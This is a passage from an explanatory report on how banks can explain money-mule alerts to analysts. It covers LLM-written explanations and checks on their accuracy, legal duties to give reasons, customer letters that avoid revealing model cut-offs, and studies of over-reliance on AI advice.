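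The choice therefore has to depend mostly on which question the analyst needs answered. For most alerts, she needs to know what triggered the alert and how much of it she would have to explain away, so the counterfactual should come first, with the baseline beside it. Past cases can follow when the alert fits a named pattern and the bank has enough closed cases to show how such cases ended. Cau and Spano also recommend combining forms so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but neither they nor the other two teams tested a combination. Each added form also takes time to read, and the student experiment suggests that analysts may not take the time.

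| Form | Best use | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Showing a supervisor or auditor what always raises an alert | Readers may mistake its limits for cut-offs; extra conditions can make it sound stronger | Weak: no clear gain in accuracy on loans (laypeople) |
| Counterfactual | Judging how much of a deviation needs an innocent explanation | Equally precise when the alert is wrong | Moderate for learning which fact is decisive; weak for better decisions (laypeople) |
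| Similar past cases | Suggesting innocent explanations and the records that settled them | The choice of cases can mislead about how common mules are | Weak: examples persuaded people but did not significantly improve decisions (laypeople) |
| Ranked list | Helping developers check the model and choose which inputs to test | Contains no cut-off and does not identify triggers | Weak: highlighting the important inputs did not significantly change minds (laypeople) |
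| Chart of attributions | Comparing the sizes of several contributions | Can persuade without helping people spot errors | Weak: no clear gain in accuracy on loans; more changes of mind about students (laypeople) |
| Chart of the account's history | Showing when behaviour changed | A cut-off drawn across past weeks is misleading | Not tested in these experiments |

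## Writing the explanation with a language model

A bank with hundreds of alerts a month may use a language model, a program that generates text, to write its explanations. OCBC did so after first giving analysts a score with a SHAP chart. Analysts found the chart slow to read and had to know how the bank defined each input. Zhang and colleagues report that an accurate model was not enough to make analysts adopt the system, and that the written explanations were critical.

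The OCBC system works in three steps:

1. A model scores each customer from 280 inputs.
2. SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and a program keeps the ten with the largest attributions, whether they raised or lowered the score.
3. A language model turns those ten into text.

For each of the ten inputs, the language model receives a plain description, the customer's value, the attribution and its direction, and the median and 90th percentile across all cases. It must answer in a fixed format that lists red flags, the reasons for them, and references to the inputs behind them. The developers' instructions forbid speculation and the use of any other input. The language model runs on the bank's own hardware, so customer data never leave the bank.

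These choices limit what the text can contain. The language model receives no cut-offs, so it would have to invent any it stated. It does receive each median, so the phrase "significantly higher than typical", quoted earlier from a real OCBC alert, omitted available figures. The format has a place for red flags but none for facts in the customer's favour, although some of the ten inputs may have lowered the score.

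### Ratings, errors and confirmed alerts at OCBC

OCBC compared three language models on 20 alerts. Evaluators who did not know which one had written a text rated it from 1 to 5:

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B (chosen) | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausibility as a mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
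| Actionability | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

An average accuracy score of 4.20 doesn't show how serious the worst errors were. It could come from 20 texts with small errors, or from 16 perfect texts and four that deserved the lowest mark. The evaluation also defined "actionability" more narrowly than this report does. Evaluators judged whether the red flags were distinct, tied to data and fit to paste into the analyst's write-up without rewording, so a text could score well and still give the analyst nothing to check.

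All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so a text that fits the facts to a known mule pattern is probably right. Fitting an innocent customer's facts to the same pattern would be a fault, and the ratings don't measure how often such a text would mislead.

The most common errors were overstating attributions, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios of incoming to outgoing money. The invented account, for example, received €38,000 and sent on €34,960, a ratio of 1.09. A ratio this close to 1 is consistent with pass-through, but a language model might write that the customer "receives more than he sends and is accumulating funds", which suggests the opposite. OCBC responded with stricter instructions and periodic human review of the texts.

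The share of alerts that were confirmed rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. This gain cannot be attributed to the explanations, because the bank replaced the rules with a model and added the text at the same time, and nobody measured the analysts' decisions with the model but without the text. The model may account for the whole gain. In tests on past cases, without explanations, about 91% of the customers it scored at 0.8 or more were mules.

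The evidence on the text itself is the opinion of a team of three analysts. They said the text reduced mental effort and helped them form a first view of an alert. One comment was that the texts "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". That could be valuable, depending on what the red flags are.

### A true reason that the analyst can hardly use

The customer's age had the largest average attribution of all 280 inputs across 400 scored customers, ahead of the number of open accounts and the time since the latest one was opened. Older customers tended to get higher scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find them easier to recruit.

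The average size of the age attribution was 1.31 on the log-odds scale. In a model whose inputs add up, like the three-input model used earlier, subtracting 1.31 from the log-odds of an account that scored 0.80 would lower its score to 0.52. Age could therefore easily decide whether an account near the threshold becomes an alert.

"The customer's age raised the score" would then be faithful, but the analyst can do little with it. She already has the date of birth, no record could explain it away, and millions of innocent people are the same age. At most, it might lead her to consider whether someone has tricked an elderly customer into passing on money, and to phone the customer before asking for a block.

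Leaving age out would cause a different problem. The analyst might find an innocent source for every payment in the explanation without ever learning that the alert depended on something else. A better solution is to run the model again with the age set to an average value. If the alert remains, the explanation can leave age to a technical record. If it disappears, the explanation should include a separate line:

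> The customer's age contributed to this alert, although age is not evidence about these payments. If the customer were of average age and everything else were the same, the account would not have reached the alert threshold.

A supervisor who frequently sees that line has reason to ask how many mules the model would miss without age as an input, and rewording the line won't reveal that number.

One of the two OCBC texts that Zhang and colleagues print may show what happens when a language model handles such an input unaided. It describes "the entity" as having existed for over 32 years and suggests an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. An analyst could not tell from the text whether the 32 years are the customer's age or the length of the customer relationship, or whether the figure raised or lowered the score.

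### Plausible falsehoods

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) found that language models often invent reasons why a seemingly reassuring fact, such as a long banking history, counts against someone. The study used 400 people whom a model had judged unfavourably, for example as credit risks or as students likely to fail. Five language models each received a person's three largest SHAP attributions and wrote an explanation addressed to that person.

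The values were mostly right, with average accuracy between 93% and nearly 100%, but the models were less reliable about direction, meaning whether a fact had counted for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction correctly 99% of the time, and GPT-4o mini only 71%. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*.

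Some errors came from ordinary expectations. In data on employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. Other errors appeared when the language model had nothing unfavourable to report. For a third of the students, all three attributions pointed towards passing, yet two of the language models wrote that some of these students had "faced challenges in the past" when they had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also changed some facts, telling employees with outside job offers that they had few.

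The student model flagged anyone with at least a 10% risk of failing, so many of the flagged students had few factors pointing to failure. An alert with a score above 0.80 will usually have more real reasons behind it, so invented reasons may be rarer. But OCBC's request for red flags could lead to the same mistake whenever one of the ten inputs lowered the score.

Choosing a more capable language model removes many, but not all, of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still put the three facts in the wrong order of importance in some texts. A bank that must keep customer data on its own machines may have fewer models to choose from.

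It would be worse to drop the attributions and ask the language model to work out the reasons itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models with LightGBM, the type of scoring model that OCBC uses, on financial data. The language models agreed with LightGBM on the direction of an input's effect only 50–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They seemed to rely on what the input names suggested.

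### Checking the text against the attributions

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to catch such errors automatically. A "narrator" turns SHAP attributions into text, and a "grader" scores the text for accuracy, completeness, style and length. Both use the language model GPT-4o. If a text scores too low, the system can withhold it and show the ordinary chart.

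The grader agreed with human judgments of accuracy on 48 of 50 test texts (96%), passing one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejecting one of the 34 accurate ones. An earlier version often missed texts that gave the right values but the wrong direction, an error that Van den Bulck and colleagues later found to be common.

Zytek and colleagues also found a trade-off between style and accuracy. With no sample texts to imitate, the narrator scored 100% for accuracy but wrote at length. With five handwritten samples, its texts became shorter and more natural, but average accuracy fell to 78%. Part of the drop came from the grader. Some samples used phrases such as "the larger file size", and the grader had no baseline for judging whether a file was large, a problem that an analyst without a baseline would share.

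*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a stricter check that uses ordinary code for the comparison. A language model extracts each input's value, direction and importance rank from the text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and the narrator rewrites the text. With the best combination of language model and design, three rounds of this process reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

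The extraction step can also fail. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar step and checked 100 of its results by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.

Vague writing can pass these checks. Van den Bulck and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the values that a text states, so a phrase like "activity rose sharply" cannot lower the score. If a bank rejects texts for wrong numbers but does not require certain numbers to appear, it will probably get texts with fewer numbers. A text that matches the SHAP table perfectly may also not identify a trigger, because the table does not identify triggers.

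### Requiring records and testing the reasons

Torres and colleagues check the text against the case as well as a list of attributions. In their system, the language model recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert and must support that recommendation with records.

A search program first collects a small set of evidence, including the alert's rule or score, transactions, customer details, policy documents and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier, and the language model must cite at least one in every paragraph. It must also list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence, which leaves a place for facts in the customer's favour that OCBC's format lacks. A verifier then checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If a check fails, the verifier returns a specific error, such as a total that conflicts with a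 transaction record, and the language model tries again.

The text can still cite records that it doesn't depend on, so the system runs two more tests. It makes a small, realistic change to a fact that the text presents as important, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation changes. It also removes a cited record and checks whether the text stops relying on it.

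Torres and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data. The main dataset contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model of a Danish bank's confidential records. They also used simulated cases with known laundering patterns.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
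| Suspicious alerts that were escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Cited records that existed | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that their citation supported | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Text adjusted properly when a key record was removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the language model records to cite. The counterfactual checks added less, except on the removal test, which closely resembles those checks.

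The remaining errors matter for a case file. Even in the full system, about one sentence in eight lacked support in the record it cited. Surprisingly, 2% of citations pointed to records that did not exist, although a program can check with certainty whether a record exists. A bank should block any explanation that cites a nonexistent record, no matter how many attempts to repair it have failed.

Counterfactual checks also need careful design. Torres and colleagues used a stand-in, either a set of rules or a small scoring model, to judge whether a changed fact altered the result. A bank explaining its own alert has to run the model that raised it, or the check may confirm a reason that the alert never depended on. The removal test can also penalise a good explanation, because if two records each prove that the payers are new, removing one should not change the result.

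For only 58% of alerts, the system found a valid change that would reverse the result. For the others, the explanation should not imply that any single fact was decisive. To save computing time, Torres and colleagues suggest running the full process only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two counterfactuals for each.

No investigator reviewed the texts, and synthetic alerts lack the gaps and contradictions of real customer files. The percentages are therefore better suited to comparing designs than to predicting how often a bank's own texts would be wrong.

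### Specialists' opinions of a written explanation

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to compare two explanations of the same alert about a suspicious cryptocurrency transaction. One listed features of the transaction. The other was a written account that placed the transaction within a known type of money laundering and added context such as news events.

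The professionals rated the written account higher than the list for trust, usefulness, ease of use, consistency, explanatory value and clarity. But they saw only two scenarios, both real anomalies, and made no decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. The written account also contained more information than the list, so the results don't separate the effect of the prose from that of the extra information.

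The statistics are hard to rely on. Na and colleagues report *p* < .001 for trust, usefulness and clarity, but their results table shows higher *p* values for clarity in both scenarios. The table gives no average ratings, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were, and it omits one of the seven qualities they set out to measure. With 24 people, the test statistic of 2.30 printed for trust in the second scenario corresponds to a *p* of about .03, not the printed *p* < .001.

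The study suggests that investigators prefer an account of where the money went to a list of features, but that preference doesn't show that they make better decisions with it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that highly rated texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, although it used language models in place of human readers.

### A procedure that leaves the facts to code

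Nearly all the errors described above arose where a language model had to copy a number, interpret it or supply a reason. A bank can take most of that work away from it:

1. Code calculates every fact, including the baseline, the dates and the cut-off, and stores each one with an identifier and a link to its source record.
2. The language model receives the facts with labels in place of the numbers. It returns sentences that contain the same labels, and it lists the identifiers that each sentence relies on.
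3. A program rejects any sentence that has no identifier, contains a number the language model wrote itself, or makes a comparison without a baseline. It also rejects a text that leaves out a required fact.
4. A second check extracts the claims from each sentence and compares their meaning and direction with the stored facts, since a sentence can cite a real record and misdescribe it.
5. If a sentence presents a fact as a trigger, code changes that fact and runs the alert model again.
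6. Code inserts the numbers. If a text fails twice, the analyst receives a fixed template.
7. Staff compare a random sample of finished texts with the underlying records.

In the second step, the language model might return this:

> The account received {inflow} in the seven days to {end date}, compared with about {usual inflow} in a usual week.

The language model cannot overstate the inflow tenfold because it never writes the figure. The third step must catch numerical claims made in words, such as "dozens of payers" and "almost all the money", as well as digits.

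If 2% of texts contain a serious error, an audit of 20 texts has a 67% chance of including none of them. The bank would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 texts a week, that takes about eight weeks, and the count should start again whenever the bank changes the language model or its instructions. The sample should include alerts that analysts closed, because an explanation may sound as plausible for an innocent club treasurer as for a money mule.

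Given these restrictions, a bank may not need the language model. Most of OCBC's 280 inputs are counts, totals, ratios and similar measures repeated over periods of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so a few dozen handwritten sentences could probably cover them. Fixed sentences are dull, but nobody has to check each explanation for invented reasons. A language model is more useful for material with no fixed form, such as the references on 16 incoming payments. There, too, each statement should link to the payments it describes.

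### Rewriting a flawed explanation

Here is an invented text about the invented account, with errors of the kinds found in these studies:

> This account shows a dramatic surge in activity. Its inflow was 9.5 times that of similar customers, adding 25.5 to the risk score. It received money from 16 new payers in high-risk countries and forwarded 92% within 24 hours. The ratio of incoming to outgoing money, 1.09, shows that the customer is accumulating funds. This is clear evidence of money laundering.

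| Claim | Error | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "9.5 times that of similar customers" | The baseline is the customer's own usual week | Compare the claim with the stored baseline |
| "Adding 25.5 to the risk score" | The attribution is 2.55, and it applies to the log-odds | Let code insert any figure; leave attributions out of the analyst's text |
| "In high-risk countries" | No record supports it | Reject claims without a source record |
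| "Accumulating funds" | Nearly all the money has left | Compare the meaning of the sentence with the outgoing payments |
| "Clear evidence of money laundering" | The facts also fit a club treasurer | Reject conclusions about guilt |

The corrected version uses the three-input model and the alert threshold of 0.80. The labels in brackets stand for links that the analyst can open:

> The account received €38,000 in the seven days to 14 March (T1), compared with about €4,000 in a usual week (B1). Sixteen of the payers were new (T2), and 92% of the money left within 24 hours (T3). With everything else unchanged, an inflow below €25,000 would not have raised this alert (M1). The first things to check are whether the new payers' references show a shared purpose (T2) and whether the outgoing payments fit that purpose (T3). The model did not use the payment references.

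T1, T2 and T3 open lists of transactions, and B1 opens the eight earlier weeks used to calculate the baseline. M1 opens the model run that produced the cut-off and shows the model's version number.

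## Giving reasons that stand up in law and in the case record

An analyst may have to justify her decision to a supervisor, the police, a court or the customer. Several laws distinguish specific reasons from generic ones, but they differ on who receives the reasons and how detailed the reasons must be.

| Law | Who receives the reasons | What the reasons must cover | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
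| Regulation B (US) | A person refused credit | The specific, principal reasons | In force |
| Bank Secrecy Act (US) | Law enforcement | What happened and why it is suspicious | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | A person subject to a fully automated decision | How the system used her data | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Organisations using high-risk systems, and their staff | How to interpret and override the output | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
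| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Tied to the same high-risk category |
| Medical device law (US) | Clinicians | The basis of the software's advice | In force; new guidance since January 2026 |

### Refusing credit

Regulation B requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The statement of reasons must be "specific" and give the "principal reason(s)", according to the text reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A generic phrase such as "elevated risk factors" would almost certainly be too vague as well.

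The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. It therefore couldn't leave out an awkward one, as a bank might be tempted to do with the customer's age in OCBC's model.

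The law requires reasons to be faithful, but not actionable. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and the notice doesn't have to include a value, baseline or cut-off. The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Lenders can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can disagree. This invented applicant has 65 points and needed 80:

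| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 40 |

She falls furthest short on credit history when compared with all applicants, but on income when compared with those who narrowly passed. The interpretation allows either method, but neither shows what would have changed the decision. With 40 points for income, she would have scored 75, and the lender would still have refused her.

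The CFPB gave more specific advice on AI in two circulars, both of which it withdrew on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and as JD Supra reported, lenders remained responsible when they used somebody else's model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. The regulation and its interpretation remain, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

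### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. The explanation was easy to understand, but it seems not to have described the assessment that led to the refusal.

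The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation.

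A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. It doesn't cover a decision an analyst makes herself after investigating an alert. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the calculation of a score as an automated decision where the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A bank whose analysts approve every alert without reviewing it could therefore have trouble arguing that a human made the decision.

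The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system. Article 86 gives people harmed by a resulting decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made it.

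The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The Act excludes fraud detection from its creditworthiness category and doesn't list banks' monitoring for money laundering, so the alert on the invented account would probably fall outside all three articles.

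### Letting clinicians check the advice

American law gives makers of medical software an incentive to explain it. Software that supports a clinician's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The fourth, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations and does not rely primarily on them.

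In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the conditions. The version of 29 January replaced one from earlier that month. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These facts are the same for every patient, so a doctor checking one recommendation also needs to know which of her patient's values led to it.

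She also needs time, which the pilots in the icing experiment did not have. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, but the agency has not specified which decisions are time-critical.

### Writing the case record

When an American bank reports a suspicion, it gives its reasons in the narrative of a suspicious activity report. Under the FFIEC guidance, the narrative should cover who, what, when, where, why and how. To explain why, the bank should describe what makes the activity unusual for this customer and contrast it with what similar customers normally do. Where possible, it should list the date and amount of each transaction instead of only a total, and any summary of the flow of funds should include where the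 money came from and where it went. A good alert explanation already contains most of these facts.

The guidance is older than most learned models and leaves open how to record their output. A sensible approach is to keep the model's contribution separate from the analyst's. Suppose she checks the invented account and finds a probable fraud. Her entry, in the bank's own file, might read:

> **What the model flagged.** On 15 March, model version 4.1 gave the account a score of 0.91, above the alert threshold of 0.80. The account received €38,000 in the seven days to 14 March, compared with about €4,000 in a usual week. Sixteen payers were new, and 92% of the money left within 24 hours. With everything else unchanged, an inflow below €25,000 would not have raised this alert. **What the analyst verified on 17 March.** The 16 new payers sent €2,100 each, €33,600 in total. Eleven wrote "flat deposit"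 as the reference and five wrote nothing. The customer sent €34,960 to four private accounts at this bank, all opened in February. The customer file shows a salaried job and no letting business. Another bank has asked for two of the payments back because its customers say the flat does not exist. The analyst has not confirmed whether that is true or whether the customer knew where the money came from. **Decision and reason.** The analyst escalated the case because the payments are consistent with deposits from victims of a rental fraud. Letting a flat could explain the incoming payments, but not the four new accounts that received the money.

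If the references had said "ski trip" and the money had gone to a coach company, the first part of the entry could have been identical. Only the second and third parts would have changed, and the analyst would have closed the alert. The model's reason is not itself evidence of wrongdoing, because it describes behaviour that innocent and guilty customers can share.

The score is a good reason to investigate the account, but it doesn't show what this customer did. The score already reflects the flagged facts, so the entry should not cite it as further evidence.

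The US Treasury's financial crimes unit and the banking regulators have explained that transactions near the $10,000 reporting limit do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (FinCEN, 2025). For a report to be required, the bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the limit. A case record entry that reads "filed because the score exceeded 0.80" would likewise leave out the reason for the suspicion.

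The analyst would start her report from the entry's second and third parts. She would list the 16 incoming payments individually, name the payers and recipients, and add a comparison with similar customers. The score and cut-off can stay in the bank's file. Banks must keep the supporting documents for five years and may retrain the model several times in that period, so the file should contain the output of the original run as well as the version number.

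Closing an alert can take much less writing. FinCEN confirmed that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require American banks to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to document one. For the ski trip, two sentences naming the club and the coach invoice would be enough. FinCEN also proposed a rule in April 2026 to judge banks' anti-money laundering programmes more by their effectiveness than by their processes. The rule was still a proposal in July, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

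### Telling the customer the truth without revealing the limits

The facts that help an analyst check an alert can also help a criminal avoid the next one. If a money mule learned the €25,000 cut-off, he could receive €24,900 a week and move almost €100,000 in four weeks without raising an alert in the three-input model. The 24-hour window might be even more useful to him, because he could receive the full €38,000 and lower the score to 0.61 by waiting another day before forwarding the money.

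Some limits have to be public, such as the $10,000 limit for reporting cash. American law therefore makes it an offence to arrange cash transactions to evade the limit (*structuring*), even if each one is below $10,000. No equivalent offence covers staying below a model's cut-off, so the bank has to keep the cut-off private. Analysts need to see it, but staff who answer customers' calls do not.

American banks may not disclose a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal its existence, and EU law also bans tipping off customers. Some banks have been so cautious that their staff were unsure what they could discuss. *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a joint statement that FinCEN and the banking regulators issued on 2 September 2026 to clarify the American rule. Banks may discuss the underlying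 transactions, including their dates, amounts and parties, even if a well-informed customer might guess that a report exists. They may also ask about the purpose of a payment and tell the customer that suspected fraud led to a restriction, but they may not reveal that they have filed a report or will file one.

If the invented bank were American and had blocked outgoing payments, it could write:

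> We have stopped outgoing payments from your account because payments you received between 8 and 14 March may be connected with fraud. Please tell us what the payments were for, how you know the senders, and why you passed the money on. You can send us messages, contracts or invoices that support your answer.

The letter and the case record contain different amounts of detail, but they don't contradict each other:

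| Information | Case record | Letter to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Every payer, recipient, date and amount | The dates of the payments in question |
| Suspicion | A probable rental fraud, with the unconfirmed points listed | "May be connected with fraud" |
| Cut-off and 24-hour window | Included | Omitted because they would help someone evade the monitoring |
| Suspicious activity report | Kept in a separate, restricted file | Not mentioned, whether or not one exists |

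The bank can check the letter by asking whether every sentence would also be true in the case record. "We have stopped payments because of a technical fault" would fail. So would "We stopped payments because you received more than €25,000", which presents a cut-off as a policy limit and leaves out the other facts. If the customer asks whether the bank has reported him, staff should always reply that they cannot discuss whether reports exist. If they said "no" whenever there was no report, a refusal to answer would reveal that a report existed.

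The same letter would not be enough for every decision. A lender refusing credit under Regulation B cannot omit a principal reason to protect its model. In Europe, a bank that makes a fully automated decision cannot refuse all explanation by calling the model a trade secret, although the GDPR allows countries to restrict the right to an explanation by law to prevent crime. How the person could use the explanation also matters. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to know what income would have been enough, and can use the answer to apply again, but the equivalent answer would tell a suspected money mule how much he can move without raising an alert.

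## Keeping explanations from making wrong alerts convincing

The case record's description of what the model flagged would be the same for a money mule and an innocent club treasurer. Every figure would be correct, and a reader would find the description equally convincing in both cases. People in the insulin experiment followed advice more often when it came with a reason, and the pilots stalled more often with a wrong display than with none. A bank that makes its explanations more specific therefore has to check how they affect decisions about innocent customers.

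### Measuring over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the percentage of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts. Under-reliance can be measured similarly, as the percentage of right answers that the person rejects.

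For alerts, following the system means escalating. Suppose analysts receive 100 alerts with generic summaries and 100 comparable alerts with specific explanations. In each batch, 60 alerts concern mules and 40 concern innocent customers. The results are invented:

| | Generic summary | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mules escalated, out of 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Innocent customers escalated, out of 40 | 12 | 18 |
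| Under-reliance | 15/60 = 25% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Over-reliance | 12/40 = 30% | 18/40 = 45% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 73 | 76 |

The analysts escalated 15 percentage points more of both groups, so they had not become better at telling mules from innocent customers. They made more correct decisions only because the batch contained more mules than innocent customers. With 40 mules and 60 innocent customers, the same escalation rates would have lowered the number of correct decisions from 72 to 69. A bank that counted only correct decisions would therefore mistake the original result for better judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

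*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to using such rates because they depend on how each decision turned out. If two loan applications are identical and only one borrower defaults, the same decision is counted as right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld would rather assess whether the person followed the system when it could be expected to do better than her. A bank can address much of this objection by calculating over-reliance only for customers whose records already showed they were innocent, such as the treasurer with the coach company's invoice.

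### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

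Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Half the clinicians also received an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
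|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reversed about a fifth of the harm, but this effect was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful effect remains possible, though even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the harm.

This result is worrying because the heatmaps exposed the fault. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. But a clinician had to work out that the highlighted bone stood for age and that age had driven the prediction to recognise the bias. An explanation such as "The model rates pneumonia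 as likely because the patient is 82; at 79 it would not have done so" would have stated the fault outright. Jabbour and colleagues tested only heatmaps, so their result is weaker evidence against explanations that name a trigger and a cut-off.

### Later experiments

Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem is not confined to heatmaps. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but over-reliance also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. This is nearly the same pattern as in the invented table. These figures imply that people were right about 62% of the time with the plain display and 67% with the rich one, when they could have reached 75% by accepting all the advice without reading it.

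*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians to medical cases with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A citation supporting the model's answer made a large difference to what they did with it:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong alone, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
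| Physician right alone, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

The comparison sorts answers by whether they had a citation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the wrong answers with citations may have been more believable for other reasons. Still, the second row is a reason for caution at a bank that expects links to source records to prevent over-reliance.

Other results are less alarming but not encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an image explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made laypeople more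 inclined to defer to an AI's skin diagnoses, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

### Making a check cheaper than the decision

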